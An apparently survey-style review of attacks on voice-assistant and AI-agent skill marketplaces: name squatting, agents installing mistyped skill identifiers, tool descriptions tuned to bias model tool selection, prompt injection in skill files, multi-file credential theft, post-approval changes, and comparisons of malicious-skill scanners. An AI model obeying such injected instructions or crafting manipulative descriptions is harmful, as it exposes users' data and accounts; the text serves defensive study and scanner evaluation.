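Reviewing skills before listing them didn't stop the attacks either. Zhang and colleagues submitted five squatting skills to Amazon and one to Google, and all six passed. "Smart gap" targeted "smart cap", and "walk log" targeted "work log". One of the Amazon skills had the same invocation name as its target, "sleep sounds", which Amazon's rules allowed at the time.

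Four harmless imitations of "sleep sounds" then ran in the live Alexa store, along with a control skill whose name resembled no other. Over three weeks, "sleep sounds please" drew 325 users and the control drew 200. Users of "sleep sounds please" quit immediately about ten times as often as users of the control (0.61 sessions per user against 0.06), as one would expect if they had reached the wrong skill. The total number of users is less clear, because the detailed results list 872 for the four skills, while the introduction gives more than 2,699 in a month.

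Speech recognition has improved since 2018, so these rates are probably too high for today's assistants, although better recognition can't distinguish two names that sound the same.

### Lookalike names and false popularity

People install agent skills by typing or clicking a name, and attackers have reused several tricks from older software registries. One is typosquatting, which means registering a name that differs slightly from a trusted one. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes typosquatted skills aimed at users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. By August 2, 2026, the registry skills.sh had counted more than 1.7 million installs of the Paperclip family. The counter doesn't identify unique users, so the number of victims could be far smaller.

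Impersonators can also copy a whole brand. The security company Snyk found a skill on ClawHub that posed as ClawHub's official command-line tool. ClawHub removed it on February 3, but Snyk then found a renamed version with nearly 100 installations. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* reports the same pattern more widely, with attackers republishing a malicious skill under new names and author accounts. Banning one name or account therefore achieves little if attackers can open another for free.

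Attackers can also fake a skill's popularity, which a cautious user might check. Li and colleagues cite the security company Mitiga, which saw automated accounts download malicious skills in bulk and leave positive reviews. They also cite a report by another company, Authmind, that one malicious skill reached the top of its category during the ClawHub campaign. They argue that popularity is the only sign of quality left when users can't verify who published a skill.

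### Names that the agent gets wrong

The agent can also install the wrong skill when the user asks for the right one. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied how OpenClaw handles requests to install skills from ClawHub. Each skill has a display name and a separate unique identifier, and the agent has to work out the identifier from the name.

OpenClaw often guessed the identifier of the skill it was asked to install. When asked for "skill vetter", the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, it never installed the right one in 40 attempts with four language models. In 38 of those attempts, it dropped the word "skill" and looked for "vetter", an identifier that nobody had registered. Spira and colleagues blame ClawHub's installation guide, which repeats the word "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as filler.

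Across 14 skills, the agent chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 attempts (90.7%). The researchers selected these skills because their names were likely to cause errors, so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate for the whole registry. But the errors do repeat, so an attacker could find out which wrong identifier an agent tends to produce and register it before anyone asks for the skill.

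Making the agent search first would help, though attackers could exploit the search ranking. In a related test with code repositories, the coding agent Cursor CLI found the right repository 93.4% of the time when it searched the web and 0.9% when it didn't. On ClawHub, the agent installs the top search result, and a skill's author can write the description to rank well. Three skills documented in Chinese didn't appear in the top ten results for an English request.

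### Descriptions written for the model

An agent with a large library of tools may choose one in two stages. A retrieval program first makes a shortlist from the tools' names and descriptions, and the language model then picks from it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents (2025)* describes an attacker who writes a tool's documentation so that the tool is both shortlisted and picked.

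Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, used a program that repeatedly edited a tool's name and description, without changing its function, to make models choose it more often. The tool's selection rate rose from about 20%, an equal share among five equivalent tools, to as much as 81%. The edits also transferred between open and closed models.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB) (2025)*, a set of tests for attacks on agents that use MCP, includes cruder methods. One gives a malicious tool a name similar to a trusted tool's, and another copies the trusted tool's description and adds a line of praise. According to *Subverting Tool Arguments (2026)*, earlier prompt-injection attacks reached success rates of up to 81.2% on this benchmark. That rate is the share of test cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, so it isn't comparable with ToolTweak's selection rate.

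Those attacks often used long or bossy descriptions, which a platform could catch. OpenAI, for instance, rejects tool descriptions longer than 1,024 characters, or roughly 250 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). But the malicious descriptions in *Subverting Tool Arguments* average only 70 tokens, so a length limit alone gives little protection.

The attacker may not need access to the target agent. In the scenario in *Spoofing the Toolbox (2026)*, the attacker practises on a substitute agent with publicly available tools and aims for a description that reads like an honest one. A name check would not catch the tool, because it impersonates nobody. A human reviewer might also miss it, because honest developers also write descriptions to get agents to choose their tools.

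The wording of descriptions could matter in Alexa+ too, since the assistant can choose an add-on that the user hasn't named.

### Unique names and checks on how they sound

The obvious defence against squatting is to reject names that are too close to existing ones. For voice skills, Kumar and colleagues proposed comparing phonemes during certification, and Zhang and colleagues built a scanner that does this. It counts the changes needed to turn one name's sounds into another's, and charges less for changes that English speakers often make. The cost of swapping phoneme α for phoneme β is

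WC(α, β) = 1 − [SF(α, β) + SF(β, α)] / [F(α) + F(β)]

Here F is how often a phoneme occurs in a list of 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations, and SF is how often one phoneme replaces the other. A common swap has a low weight, and one that never occurs has a weight of 1.

Zhang and colleagues ran the scanner on 19,670 Alexa skills. Excluding names with identical spellings, 531 skills sounded exactly like another skill. Allowing a phonetic distance of up to 1 raised the number to 2,630, or 13% of those scanned. The scanner also searched for names that completed a likely request. It found "me a dog fact", whose developer probably wanted the skill to open when people said "tell me a dog fact".

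Choosing the cut-off is difficult. In the researchers' experiments, real recognition errors had a cost of 1.8 for synthetic voices and 3.4 for human speakers. A store that flagged only names within a cost of 1 would miss many of these errors, but raising the limit to 3.4 would probably flag a large share of its honest developers.

Requiring unique names causes its own problems. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) counted 8,978 Alexa skills that shared an invocation phrase with at least one other, and it isn't clear which of them Amazon should remove. First-come registration can also reward squatters. On Google's platform, outsiders claimed phrases close to the names of Lyft and Papa John's, which kept the companies from using those phrases.

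Amazon's guidelines prohibited similar-sounding names by then, but Amazon still certified a skill called "Phitbit" that Hooda and colleagues submitted. Its reviewers stopped them from copying Fitbit's graphics but let them list Fitbit's login and privacy-policy addresses. During one round of review, when reviewers asked for Phitbit, the real Fitbit skill opened instead. The researchers never published Phitbit, so no customer used it.

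Unique identifiers protect only the names of agent skills that already exist. ClawHub's identifiers were already unique, but OpenClaw kept generating ones that didn't exist. Spira and colleagues suggest that registries predict the likely wrong identifiers, reserve them and redirect them to the intended skill. This seems to require little work for a few hundred popular skills, though registries would have to repeat it whenever the models or the installation guide changed.

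### What SkillFence's two figures mean

SkillFence, built by Hooda and colleagues, uses a person's other activity to work out which skill they want. Someone who often visits Fitbit's website, for example, probably wants the Fitbit skill when they say "Fitbit". A browser extension reads the user's browsing history and list of Android apps, enables the matching Alexa skills and disables others that sound similar. In the researchers' tests, Alexa never opened a disabled skill when the intended one was enabled.

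SkillFence also has to identify Fitbit's real skill. An impostor can put Fitbit's web address in its listing but can't edit Fitbit's website, so SkillFence looks for a link from that website to the skill's page on Amazon.

Using data from 116 Alexa users, Hooda and colleagues report that SkillFence secured 90.83% of the skills a user needs and wrongly disabled the other 9.17%. Its false acceptance rate, the share of confusable skills it left enabled, was 19.83%. If a user needed ten skills and each had ten similar-sounding skills, SkillFence would disable about one needed skill, which the user would have to re-enable by hand, and leave about 20 of the 100 similar-sounding skills enabled.

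Neither figure measures the chance that an attack succeeds. The paper defines "secured" generously, counting a needed skill as long as SkillFence doesn't disable it, even if skills with similar names stay enabled. Those other skills were ordinary ones, and few if any were known to be malicious. Playing the users' requests to Alexa gives a more practical measure. The share that opened the wrong skill fell from 6.2% to 1.8%, and the share that opened the right one rose from 68% to 86%. The rest opened nothing.

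These results also depended on manual work, because 72 of the 162 skills in the users' data had no link from the company's website and the researchers had to verify and add them by hand. Among 3,659 Alexa skills that connect to a user's account elsewhere, their automatic search found links for only 474 (13%). Unless more companies add such links, SkillFence would protect far fewer people than these results suggest. An attacker could also register several similar names and would need only one of them to stay enabled.

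### Verified publishers

Agent registries could apply the same idea more directly by having verified publishers sign their skills, as Li and colleagues recommend. A digital signature lets a registry confirm that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. If the registry also checks who holds the key, a stranger can't publish as Fitbit. Li and colleagues say this would work within the current skill format and point to a curated registry that already scans and signs skills. But they found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity.

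Verification would work best against impersonation of known companies, and would help less with the many skills from unknown publishers. In the sample Pandey and colleagues studied, 2,392 publishers had listed 6,309 skills, with a median of one each. Users learn little from a confirmed name if its owner has no record to examine, although verification may deter attackers who don't want the police to find them.

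A genuine publisher can also lose control of a skill. An attacker who steals the account or signing key can send a malicious update to everyone who already trusts the skill, and the signature will still be valid. Many marketplaces only link to code that authors keep on GitHub, so control of a skill can also change there. *Context Matters* showed that attackers could hijack skills listed in two marketplaces, so a listing that users already knew could lead them to an attacker's code.

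Verifying a publisher's identity also doesn't establish that the publisher is honest. The financial-adviser skill that earned its publisher hidden commissions could have carried a verified name. The skills in the Paperclip family were clean while they gathered their first installs, and became malicious only on July 11. Checking their publisher's passport in June would have confirmed the publisher's identity but given no warning of the attack.

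## Testing voice skills before they are listed

A store can't tell what a skill will do from knowing who published it, so it also has to test the skill. Amazon and Google tested voice skills before listing them and called the process certification. Most published evidence on how well certification worked comes from 2019 to 2021. The pass rates from those years are out of date, because Google has closed its store and Amazon says it has added checks. But Amazon still lets developers run a skill's code on their own servers, which was one of the main reasons certification failed.

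### What the reviewer can see

A developer who wants to list an Alexa skill submits four things:

- The interaction model, which contains the invocation name, the intents and the sample utterances. An utterance can include slots, which are blanks that capture part of what the user says, such as a city or a first name.
- The address of the server that will answer requests.
- The store listing, with a description, a category and sometimes a link to a privacy policy.
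- A compliance form, on which the developer declares whether the skill collects personal information, carries advertising or is meant for children under 13.

*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the checks that followed. Amazon looked for misuse of brand names, tried the sample utterances, compared the skill's behaviour with its description and made sure the privacy link worked. It also sent the skill's server requests without Amazon's digital signature, which a properly configured server should refuse.

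That last check protects the connection between Alexa and the server. Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills* still includes such rules. For example, developers who run their own server must give it a valid certificate. A server that meets these rules can still send the user a harmful reply.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"*, compare this process with the review of Android apps. An Android developer uploads a package containing the program, and a new one for every update, so reviewers can examine the code even if the developer has made it hard to read. The reviewer of a voice skill can read the submitted material and talk to the skill, but sees only the replies that the server sends during the test. Amazon reviews the skill again if the developer later changes the interaction model, but not if the developer changes the code on the server.

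The interaction model limits what a developer can change later. Alexa forwards a user's words only if they match an utterance the developer has registered, so a skill with no suitable slot can't easily start collecting street addresses after approval. A reviewer who finds a slot for phone numbers in a quiz skill therefore has good reason to ask what it is for.

### How 234 rule-breaking skills passed

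Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, tested certification by submitting skills that deliberately broke the stores' rules. Between April 2019 and July 2020 they sent 234 skills to Amazon and 381 to Google, covering 55 rules on content and privacy. They kept most of the skills very simple so that a reviewer would easily find the violation. Some gave a single fact and stopped, while others told a story and asked for personal information in the opening sentence.

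| Store and category | Submitted | Eventually certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon certified 193 of the 234 skills (82%) on the first attempt. It rejected the other 41, citing a policy violation in 32 cases and a user interface problem in nine. The researchers then changed the server code so that the violation appeared only after several sessions, and resubmitted the skills. Thirty-eight passed on the second attempt and three needed further attempts. The same method did not get 233 of the Google skills certified.

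The 100% figure therefore applies to a developer who keeps trying. The violations varied a lot in seriousness. One skill gave stock prices without warning that they might be out of date, and another asked travellers for their passport number. None of the tests involved smart-home devices such as door locks.

Google's reviewers noticed fewer violations than its lower pass rate suggests. For ethical reasons, the researchers had the riskier skills announce that they contained prohibited content for testing, and Google rejected some of these because they looked like unfinished tests. Amazon's reviewers heard similar announcements but never rejected a skill because of them.

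Cheng and colleagues found other signs that Amazon's review was superficial:

- Reviewers usually tried fewer than three voice responses.
- The researchers submitted 20 skills from one account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all 20 the same day.
- Amazon rejected a skill containing hate speech twice, for different stated reasons, and then certified it with the same content.
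- In a children's skill that asked for the user's full name, someone or something on Amazon's side entered full names during the test, and the skill still passed. The developer's form had stated that it collected no personal information.

The children's skill suggests that Amazon gave more weight to the developer's declaration than to the test. Amazon rejected skills whose developers declared a violation on the form, so the form mostly caught developers who answered honestly.

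The experiment carried risks for customers and reviewers. The researchers' university approved it and waived the requirement to get reviewers' consent, since telling them would have changed the results. The spoken warnings gave reviewers a chance to stop before the worst content. As soon as a skill passed, the researchers removed the prohibited content and deleted any data it had collected. They left the harmless version in the store for a few days to check its usage figures. Some customers had enabled the skills but, judging by the figures, none had been affected.

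Cheng and colleagues also checked whether real developers had got similar skills past review. They tested 755 of the 3,401 children's skills on Alexa, choosing those with a privacy policy or poor ratings, and confirmed violations in 31, of which 18 appeared to collect personal data. They also tested all 114 of Google's children's skills and found one with a violation. In their survey of 203 users, 71% of Alexa users and 90% of Google users said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content.

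### False names and changes after approval

Lentzsch and colleagues studied the Alexa stores of seven countries in January 2020. They collected 150,708 listings, which covered 90,194 different skills. In the US store, 9,948 skills shared an invocation name with at least one other skill, and 81 used the name "space facts".

It is not clear how Alexa chose among skills with the same name. In ten groups of such skills, Cheng and colleagues found that Alexa opened the one with the most reviews, and they worried that attackers could use fake reviews to get their skills chosen. Lentzsch and colleagues found the same correlation and tried to exploit it by publishing two skills with one name and having 12 volunteers rate the one Alexa wasn't choosing. Alexa kept opening the other one. Perhaps skills collect ratings because Alexa opens them, and not the other way round, but the experiment tested only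 one pair of skills.

The developer names shown in the store were no more reliable. Amazon let the researchers publish skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, and stopped them only when they tried Philips. On the review page for the fake Ring skill, the developer's name linked to Ring's real products. A customer could easily have given such a skill the password to a real Ring account.

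The researchers also showed how a developer could change a skill after approval. They submitted a trip planner that had an intent for receiving a phone number but never asked for one during the review. After Amazon approved the skill, they changed the server code so that the skill offered to text the itinerary and asked for the user's number, and Amazon didn't review the change.

Su and colleagues needed even less preparation, because their skill used only the answers "yes" and "no". It first asked whether the user wanted to hear a joke, and they later changed the question to "Are you home alone?" Checking slots does not prevent this, because "yes" can answer any yes-or-no question.

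A skill can also get around Alexa's permission system by asking users for their data aloud. To read the phone number stored in a customer's Amazon account, a skill must request permission in the Alexa app and provide a privacy policy. Lentzsch and colleagues built a skill that asked for the number in conversation instead, and Amazon certified it even though it used Amazon's own slot type for phone numbers.

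To estimate how many skills used personal data without the matching permission, Lentzsch and colleagues searched the descriptions of US skills. They read the 1,482 candidates, opened the 358 that still looked relevant, and confirmed 169. Of these, 166 asked for the data by voice and three used another route, such as sending the user to a website. About 60% had no privacy policy. The total is a minimum, because the search could find only skills whose descriptions mentioned the data. The researchers thought most of these skills were probably harmless, and they found no systematic malicious use of confusable names. Their study is therefore strong evidence that attackers could have got through certification, but not that many had done so.

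### Amazon's reply and later changes

In February 2021, an Amazon spokesperson responded to the study by telling Threatpost (2021) that the company reviewed security during certification, continually monitored live skills, and blocked or quickly deactivated any offending skills it identified. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson didn't dispute any particular finding, although Threatpost presented the response as a dismissal. Nor did the spokesperson say how many skills Amazon had removed or how long they had been available. Monitoring live skills is the right kind of defence against changes made after approval, but outsiders can't judge from the statement whether Amazon's monitoring worked.

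Some outside evidence does point to improvement. *SkillVet* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, 2021) examined 199,295 Alexa skills and found poor privacy practices in about 43% of those that requested permissions. The researchers reported the problems to Amazon and say that these no longer posed a threat by the time they submitted the paper.

But other possible violations remained in the store. *Analyzing Ad Prevalence, Characteristics, and Compliance in Alexa Skills*, a more recent survey of 45,477 skills, found advertising or promotional content in 13.58% of them. Its automated classifier marked about 29% of the ads as possible policy violations.

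Google removed the children's skill that Cheng and colleagues reported. It also withdrew a slot type that could capture anything a user said and had made it easy for developers to start collecting new kinds of data after approval.

### Testing a skill by talking to it

A human reviewer who tries three replies will miss most of a long conversation, so researchers built programs that talk to skills automatically. *SkillExplorer* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested 28,904 Alexa skills and 1,897 Google skills. It found 1,141 that asked for private information without following the stores' rules, and 68 that kept listening after the user told them to stop.

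Young, Liao and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *SkillDetective*. Their program types messages into the simulators that Amazon and Google provide for developers, starting with a sample phrase from the skill's store page. It classifies each reply as a statement or one of five types of question, such as a yes-or-no question or a choice from a list, and generates suitable answers.

The program treats the conversation as a tree, where each reply from the skill is a node and each possible answer is a branch. Suppose a bedtime-story skill opens with "Would you like a story?" The program answers "yes" and saves "no" for later. The skill then asks, "Pirates or dragons?", and the program answers "pirates" and saves "dragons". If the skill asks for the listener's name, the program supplies one from an invented user profile. When the story ends, the program restarts the skill and answers "yes"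 and then "dragons". It keeps restarting the skill until it has tried every saved answer or reached a limit.

The program looks for requests for private data by searching the replies for 21 kinds of personal information, such as "your address", and for common phrases such as "how old are you". It then applies the rules for the skill's category. A children's skill may not ask for such data at all, while most other skills may if their privacy policy discloses it. The program also transcribes audio files and extracts text from images.

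Young and colleagues rebuilt SkillExplorer from its published description and compared the two programs. They mapped each test skill's conversation tree by hand to measure how much of it each program reached.

| Test | SkillExplorer, rebuilt | SkillDetective |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes reached in 64 simple skills | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| Nodes reached in 100 more complex skills | 78.5% | 92.1% |
| Skills caught, of 61 that asked for private data | 41 (67%) | 50 (82%) |
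| Average time per skill | About 11 minutes | About 14 minutes |

These figures probably overstate both programs' performance. The 61 skills came from a list of skills that SkillExplorer's developers had already identified as collecting data, so it would leave out any whose questions were too well hidden for their method. Young and colleagues separately checked 100 randomly chosen skills by hand and found violations in 11, nine of which their program had caught.

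SkillDetective flagged 6,079 of 54,055 Alexa skills (11.2%) and 175 of 5,583 Google skills (3.1%) as potentially breaking at least one rule. Most of the violations were minor. On Alexa, 3,464 skills asked users for a positive rating, and 1,709 health skills lacked a notice that they were no substitute for medical advice. Only 590 skills broke more than one rule, so at least three-quarters of the flagged Alexa skills had one or both of these problems. Nearly all of these problems were visible in the store description, so a reviewer could have found them without opening the skill.

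The more worrying results involve fewer skills. Thirty-four children's skills collected personal data, 19 of them in their first reply. Outside the children's and health categories, 623 Alexa skills collected data but had a missing, incomplete or false privacy policy.

Young and colleagues report that 78% of violations appeared within the first three exchanges. This doesn't show that a short test is enough, because the program saved time by exploring no more than seven levels of the conversation for most skills, and it couldn't have found anything deeper in those. Even with that limit, a single copy of the program would have needed nearly eight months, running continuously, to test all the Alexa skills. It also couldn't test skills that require a linked account, which include many that control locks and other devices in the home.

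### What a test conversation misses

Exploring every branch of a conversation would still show only how the skill behaved for one user at one time. Some skills pick their replies at random. If a forbidden reply appears in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer who runs three test sessions has about a 14% chance of seeing a reply that appears in 5% of sessions. Raising that chance to 90% would take 45 sessions.

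More sessions don't help if the reply depends on a condition that the test never meets. The skill's replies could change on a certain date, in the weeks after certification, or depending on the user. Alexa hides customers' identities from developers but gives each customer a fixed identifier within a skill, so the server can recognise returning users. A tester with a fresh account would see only what the skill shows to new users.

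A skill's content can also change without any change to its code. Su and colleagues point out that a news skill may read its headlines from the developer's website. The developer can show harmless articles during the review and replace them later. An honest developer's skill could turn harmful if someone else took over a website it relies on.

McClaran, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Alexa Is Dynamic Content Safe*, found that 34% of the Alexa skills they studied had changing content and 95% used outside resources. They judged that 7% of the conversations contained potentially harmful or privacy-infringing exchanges connected with changing content. A store can't ban all changing content, because most of it is presumably harmless, such as weather forecasts.

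A store could repeat its tests at unpredictable times and with different accounts. Using many human testers might also help. In *Can Humans Detect Malicious Always-Listening Assistants?* (2022), individuals trying out voice apps detected between 7.5% and 75% of the malicious ones, depending on the type of attack, and groups did much better collectively. But a delayed attack would still work until the next test, and by then a user may have given away a phone number.

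Cheng and colleagues recommend reviewing a skill again after every change and requiring developers to let the store read their server code. *SkillScanner* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that analyses a skill's code while the developer is still writing it. Code analysis can find a condition or a hidden question that no test conversation has triggered.

Amazon could have inspected the code of most skills in the certification experiment, because 203 of the 234 ran on hosting that Amazon provides through Alexa. It locked their code during the review and unlocked it afterwards, so it could also have kept the code locked until it had checked each update. For skills on outside servers, a developer could show Amazon one version of the code and run another. Wherever a news skill is hosted, its code wouldn't reveal what its website will publish later.

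## Scanning agent skills before they are listed

An agent skill is easier to inspect than a voice skill because its instructions and scripts usually come in a folder that the registry can search. But Guo and colleagues cite a rise in new skills on major platforms from fewer than 50 a day to more than 500 within weeks, too many for a small team to read carefully. Registries therefore use scanners, programs that inspect a skill and label it safe or malicious.

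A scanner's recall is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. Precision depends on how common malicious skills are, so a scanner that does well in a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills can still produce mostly false alarms in a registry where few skills are malicious.

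### Fixed rules and known files

The cheapest scanners apply fixed rules to a skill's text and code without running anything. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combine five such checks:

1. Count risky keywords and commands, using more than 50 weighted search patterns.
2. Look for statistically odd content, such as the near-random characters that encryption produces.
3. Trace data from a sensitive source to an outlet, for example from a stored password to a web request.
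4. Look for unusual combinations of software libraries.
5. Compare the abilities declared in SKILL.md with what the code does.

Each check produces a score sᵢ, which can be read as running from 0 to 100, and the scanner adds them up:

S = 0.15s₁ + 0.20s₂ + 0.30s₃ + 0.15s₄ + 0.10s₅ + bonus

The bonus is 5 points if two independent checks find something and 10 if three or more do. The scanner flags a skill at 25 points. Only the third check can trigger a flag by itself, because it can add 30 points for a complete path from a password to an outside server, while the other checks add at most 20 each.

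Chen and colleagues tested the scanner on 266 malicious skills they had made and 2,000 public skills they treated as harmless. It flagged 93% of the skills built to send data out, but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or important ones. The scanner flagged five of 12 prompt injections, and those five contained blocks of code. When the researchers ran it on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills, the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools, which need dangerous-looking commands to work.

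Antivirus software compares files with known malicious ones. The strictest comparison uses a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs each file through many companies' antivirus engines. Its plugin for agents has an optional blocking mode that stops only files whose hash exactly matches that of something already flagged (VirusTotal, 2026). Exact matching rarely produces a false alarm, but it misses newly written malicious programs and instructions.

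### Language models and sandboxes

A language model can read SKILL.md and the scripts together and judge whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. Tencent's *When AI Learns to Backstab* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors, hidden commands and risky settings, then rechecks each suspicious point to reduce false alarms. The scanner found instructions for stealing login keys in a tampered copy of a skill for testing web applications.

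This kind of scanner doesn't need a telltale keyword, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, warn that text inside a skill can mislead the model inspecting it. The scanner reads the attacker's words as part of its input, just as the agent would.

Another difficulty is telling a risky design from a hostile one. On the registry skills.sh, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *virustotal-automation* (2026) gives a high-risk "fail" to a skill that has the agent fetch plans from an outside server and follow them. Anyone who took over that server could direct the agent, so the warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that the skill's author meant harm.

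A sandbox scanner runs the skill in an isolated environment and records what it does, as Liu and colleagues did before confirming 157 skills as malicious. This can expose behaviour that scrambled code conceals, but some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and does nothing malicious if it is.

Sandbox results may be hard to repeat, too. Wang and colleagues retrieved 57 of the 157 skills and reran the published detection pipeline on them, but it detected only six. They give no reason for the drop, but most of the original skills ran code from remote servers, some of which may have gone offline.

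### How MalSkills connects evidence across files

Wang and colleagues built MalSkills, a scanner for attacks spread over several files. In their main example, a skill offers to diagnose remote access problems. SKILL.md has the agent bundle diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud login details to the bundle and gives a server address, and a script uploads the bundle there. Each step has an innocent explanation, and no single file describes the whole theft.

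MalSkills is a neuro-symbolic scanner, meaning that it combines a language model with fixed logical rules. It works in three stages:

1. *Extracting operations.* A set of 2,665 rules searches code in ten programming languages for sensitive operations, such as reading a file or contacting a server. A language model looks for operations that the rules miss, including ones that appear only in prose. The model has to report the evidence and its location, not a verdict. If it repeatedly finds the same pattern, the system can turn that pattern into a new rule.
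2. *Connecting them.* The program builds a graph that links each operation to its file, to the things it acts on and to the data that passes between operations. In the example, a path in the graph leads from the login details to the upload.
3. *Judging the result.* Fixed patterns search the graph for known kinds of attack, such as a secret flowing to an outside server. The language model then reads a summary of the relevant part and judges it in context, which also lets it catch attacks that fit no pattern.

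On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and raised 5 false alarms. Cisco's Skill Scanner, using the same language model, caught 93 but raised 22 false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of MalSkills to see which mattered. It caught only 27 malicious skills without the rules in the first stage, and false alarms rose from five to 49 without the model in the last stage. Removing the model from the first stage made it miss just one more malicious skill, and removing the fixed patterns from the last stage changed nothing.

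MalSkills' results also depended on the model it used. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the default GPT-5.3-Codex, MalSkills caught 70 malicious skills and raised 14 false alarms. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it caught 95 and raised 24 false alarms.

These malicious skills all came from publicly reported attacks on ClawHub. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 and had 100 left after removing exact duplicates. The test is therefore better evidence about known campaigns than about new kinds of attack, and it may understate the benefit of the parts of MalSkills designed for unfamiliar attacks.

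### Twelve scanner configurations on the same skills

Guo and colleagues ran a larger comparison with *MalSkillBench*. The 3,944 malicious skills consisted of the 3,214 that they had generated and checked, the 703 from ClawHub and 27 from the scanners' own test files. The 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. The researchers tested 12 scanner configurations, counting some scanners twice because they work with or without a language model. Five of the results show the range:

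| Scanner | Method | Recall | Precision | False alarms in 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 78.5% | 384 |
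| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 |

Adding a language model to Cisco's rules raised recall from 35.6% to 92.7% but nearly quadrupled the false alarms. Guo and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to steps that benign and malicious skills share, such as installing a helper program or requesting an access key.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal by the time Guo and colleagues did the study. The test may therefore have left out skills that VirusTotal had wrongly flagged, which would make its count of four false alarms too low. The researchers also relied on that screening and the skills' popularity to judge them harmless, instead of checking all 4,000 by hand.

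The test used small, inexpensive language models, and results can change with the model. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *SKILLLITE* with a model small enough to run on local hardware. The false-positive rate rose from 37% to 46% for Cisco's scanner and from 16% to 23% for Tencent's. Some of the difference may come from changes in the scanners themselves.

Outsiders can't easily recheck the generated skills either. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) states that the public version of the benchmark leaves out the records of what each skill did when it ran.

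### Why injected text is harder to detect

Most scanners caught a smaller share of attacks in a skill's instructions than in its code. Tencent's scanner caught 99.2% of code injections but 74.8% of prompt injections. Cisco's scanner caught 96.5% and 83.1% when it used a model, and 46.9% and 18.7% when it used only rules.

Malicious code eventually has to open a file, start a program or contact a server, and a scanner can look for signs of those actions. Malicious text is harder to detect because it may contain only ordinary sentences. Legitimate skills also assign the agent a role, tell it how to answer and set it a goal, so the scanner has to determine whether such instructions serve the user's task.

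The two model-based scanners were worst at catching attacks that slanted what the agent wrote. Tencent's caught 35.8% of them and Cisco's 32.1%. The financial-adviser skill with the hidden commissions is a real example of this kind of harm.

Sentry's full mode was the exception, catching 97.6% of prompt injections and more than 91% of the attacks in every category of behaviour. It also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills. The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection.

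### Why VirusTotal looks much better on real attacks

VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills in the benchmark that attackers had published on ClawHub, but only 21.6% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark, so it must have caught only about 7% of the rest.

The ClawHub skills were unusually well suited to detection by antivirus software, because 609 of the 703 were meant to get a malicious program onto the user's computer. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these, but only three of the 33 skills that stole credentials directly and three of the 18 that sent files to an outsider.

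Timing probably helped too, since the ClawHub samples came from publicly reported attacks that antivirus companies could already have studied. As early as February 2, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. A test on known samples doesn't measure how quickly the engines would recognise a new campaign.

Guo and colleagues say that testing on only the ClawHub samples would move VirusTotal from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. This overstates the change, since Cisco's scanner with a model caught 98.2% of those samples, and the published breakdown by behaviour implies that Sentry's full mode caught at least 92%. But VirusTotal did overtake most of the others, including Tencent's scanner, which caught 74.0%. A registry that tested only on attacks it had already seen could therefore easily choose the wrong tool.

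The generated skills have the opposite bias. They cover all 108 attack combinations in roughly equal numbers, though attackers have so far used a few of them repeatedly. A registry needs results from both sets to judge how well a scanner handles current attacks and what might get through if attackers changed their methods.

### Why borrowed tools don't work when combined

Registries could save effort by reusing existing security tools. Guo and colleagues tested 11 of them on the same skills. Five were scanners for malicious software packages, and six were defences against prompt injection.

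None of the tools tested was accurate enough to use alone. Microsoft's package scanner, OSSGadget, caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones. GuardDog, another package scanner, flagged only 49 harmless skills but caught just 15.4% of the malicious ones. Among the prompt-injection defences, Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the test, while Llama Guard 3 flagged only six harmless skills but caught just 12.9% of the malicious ones.

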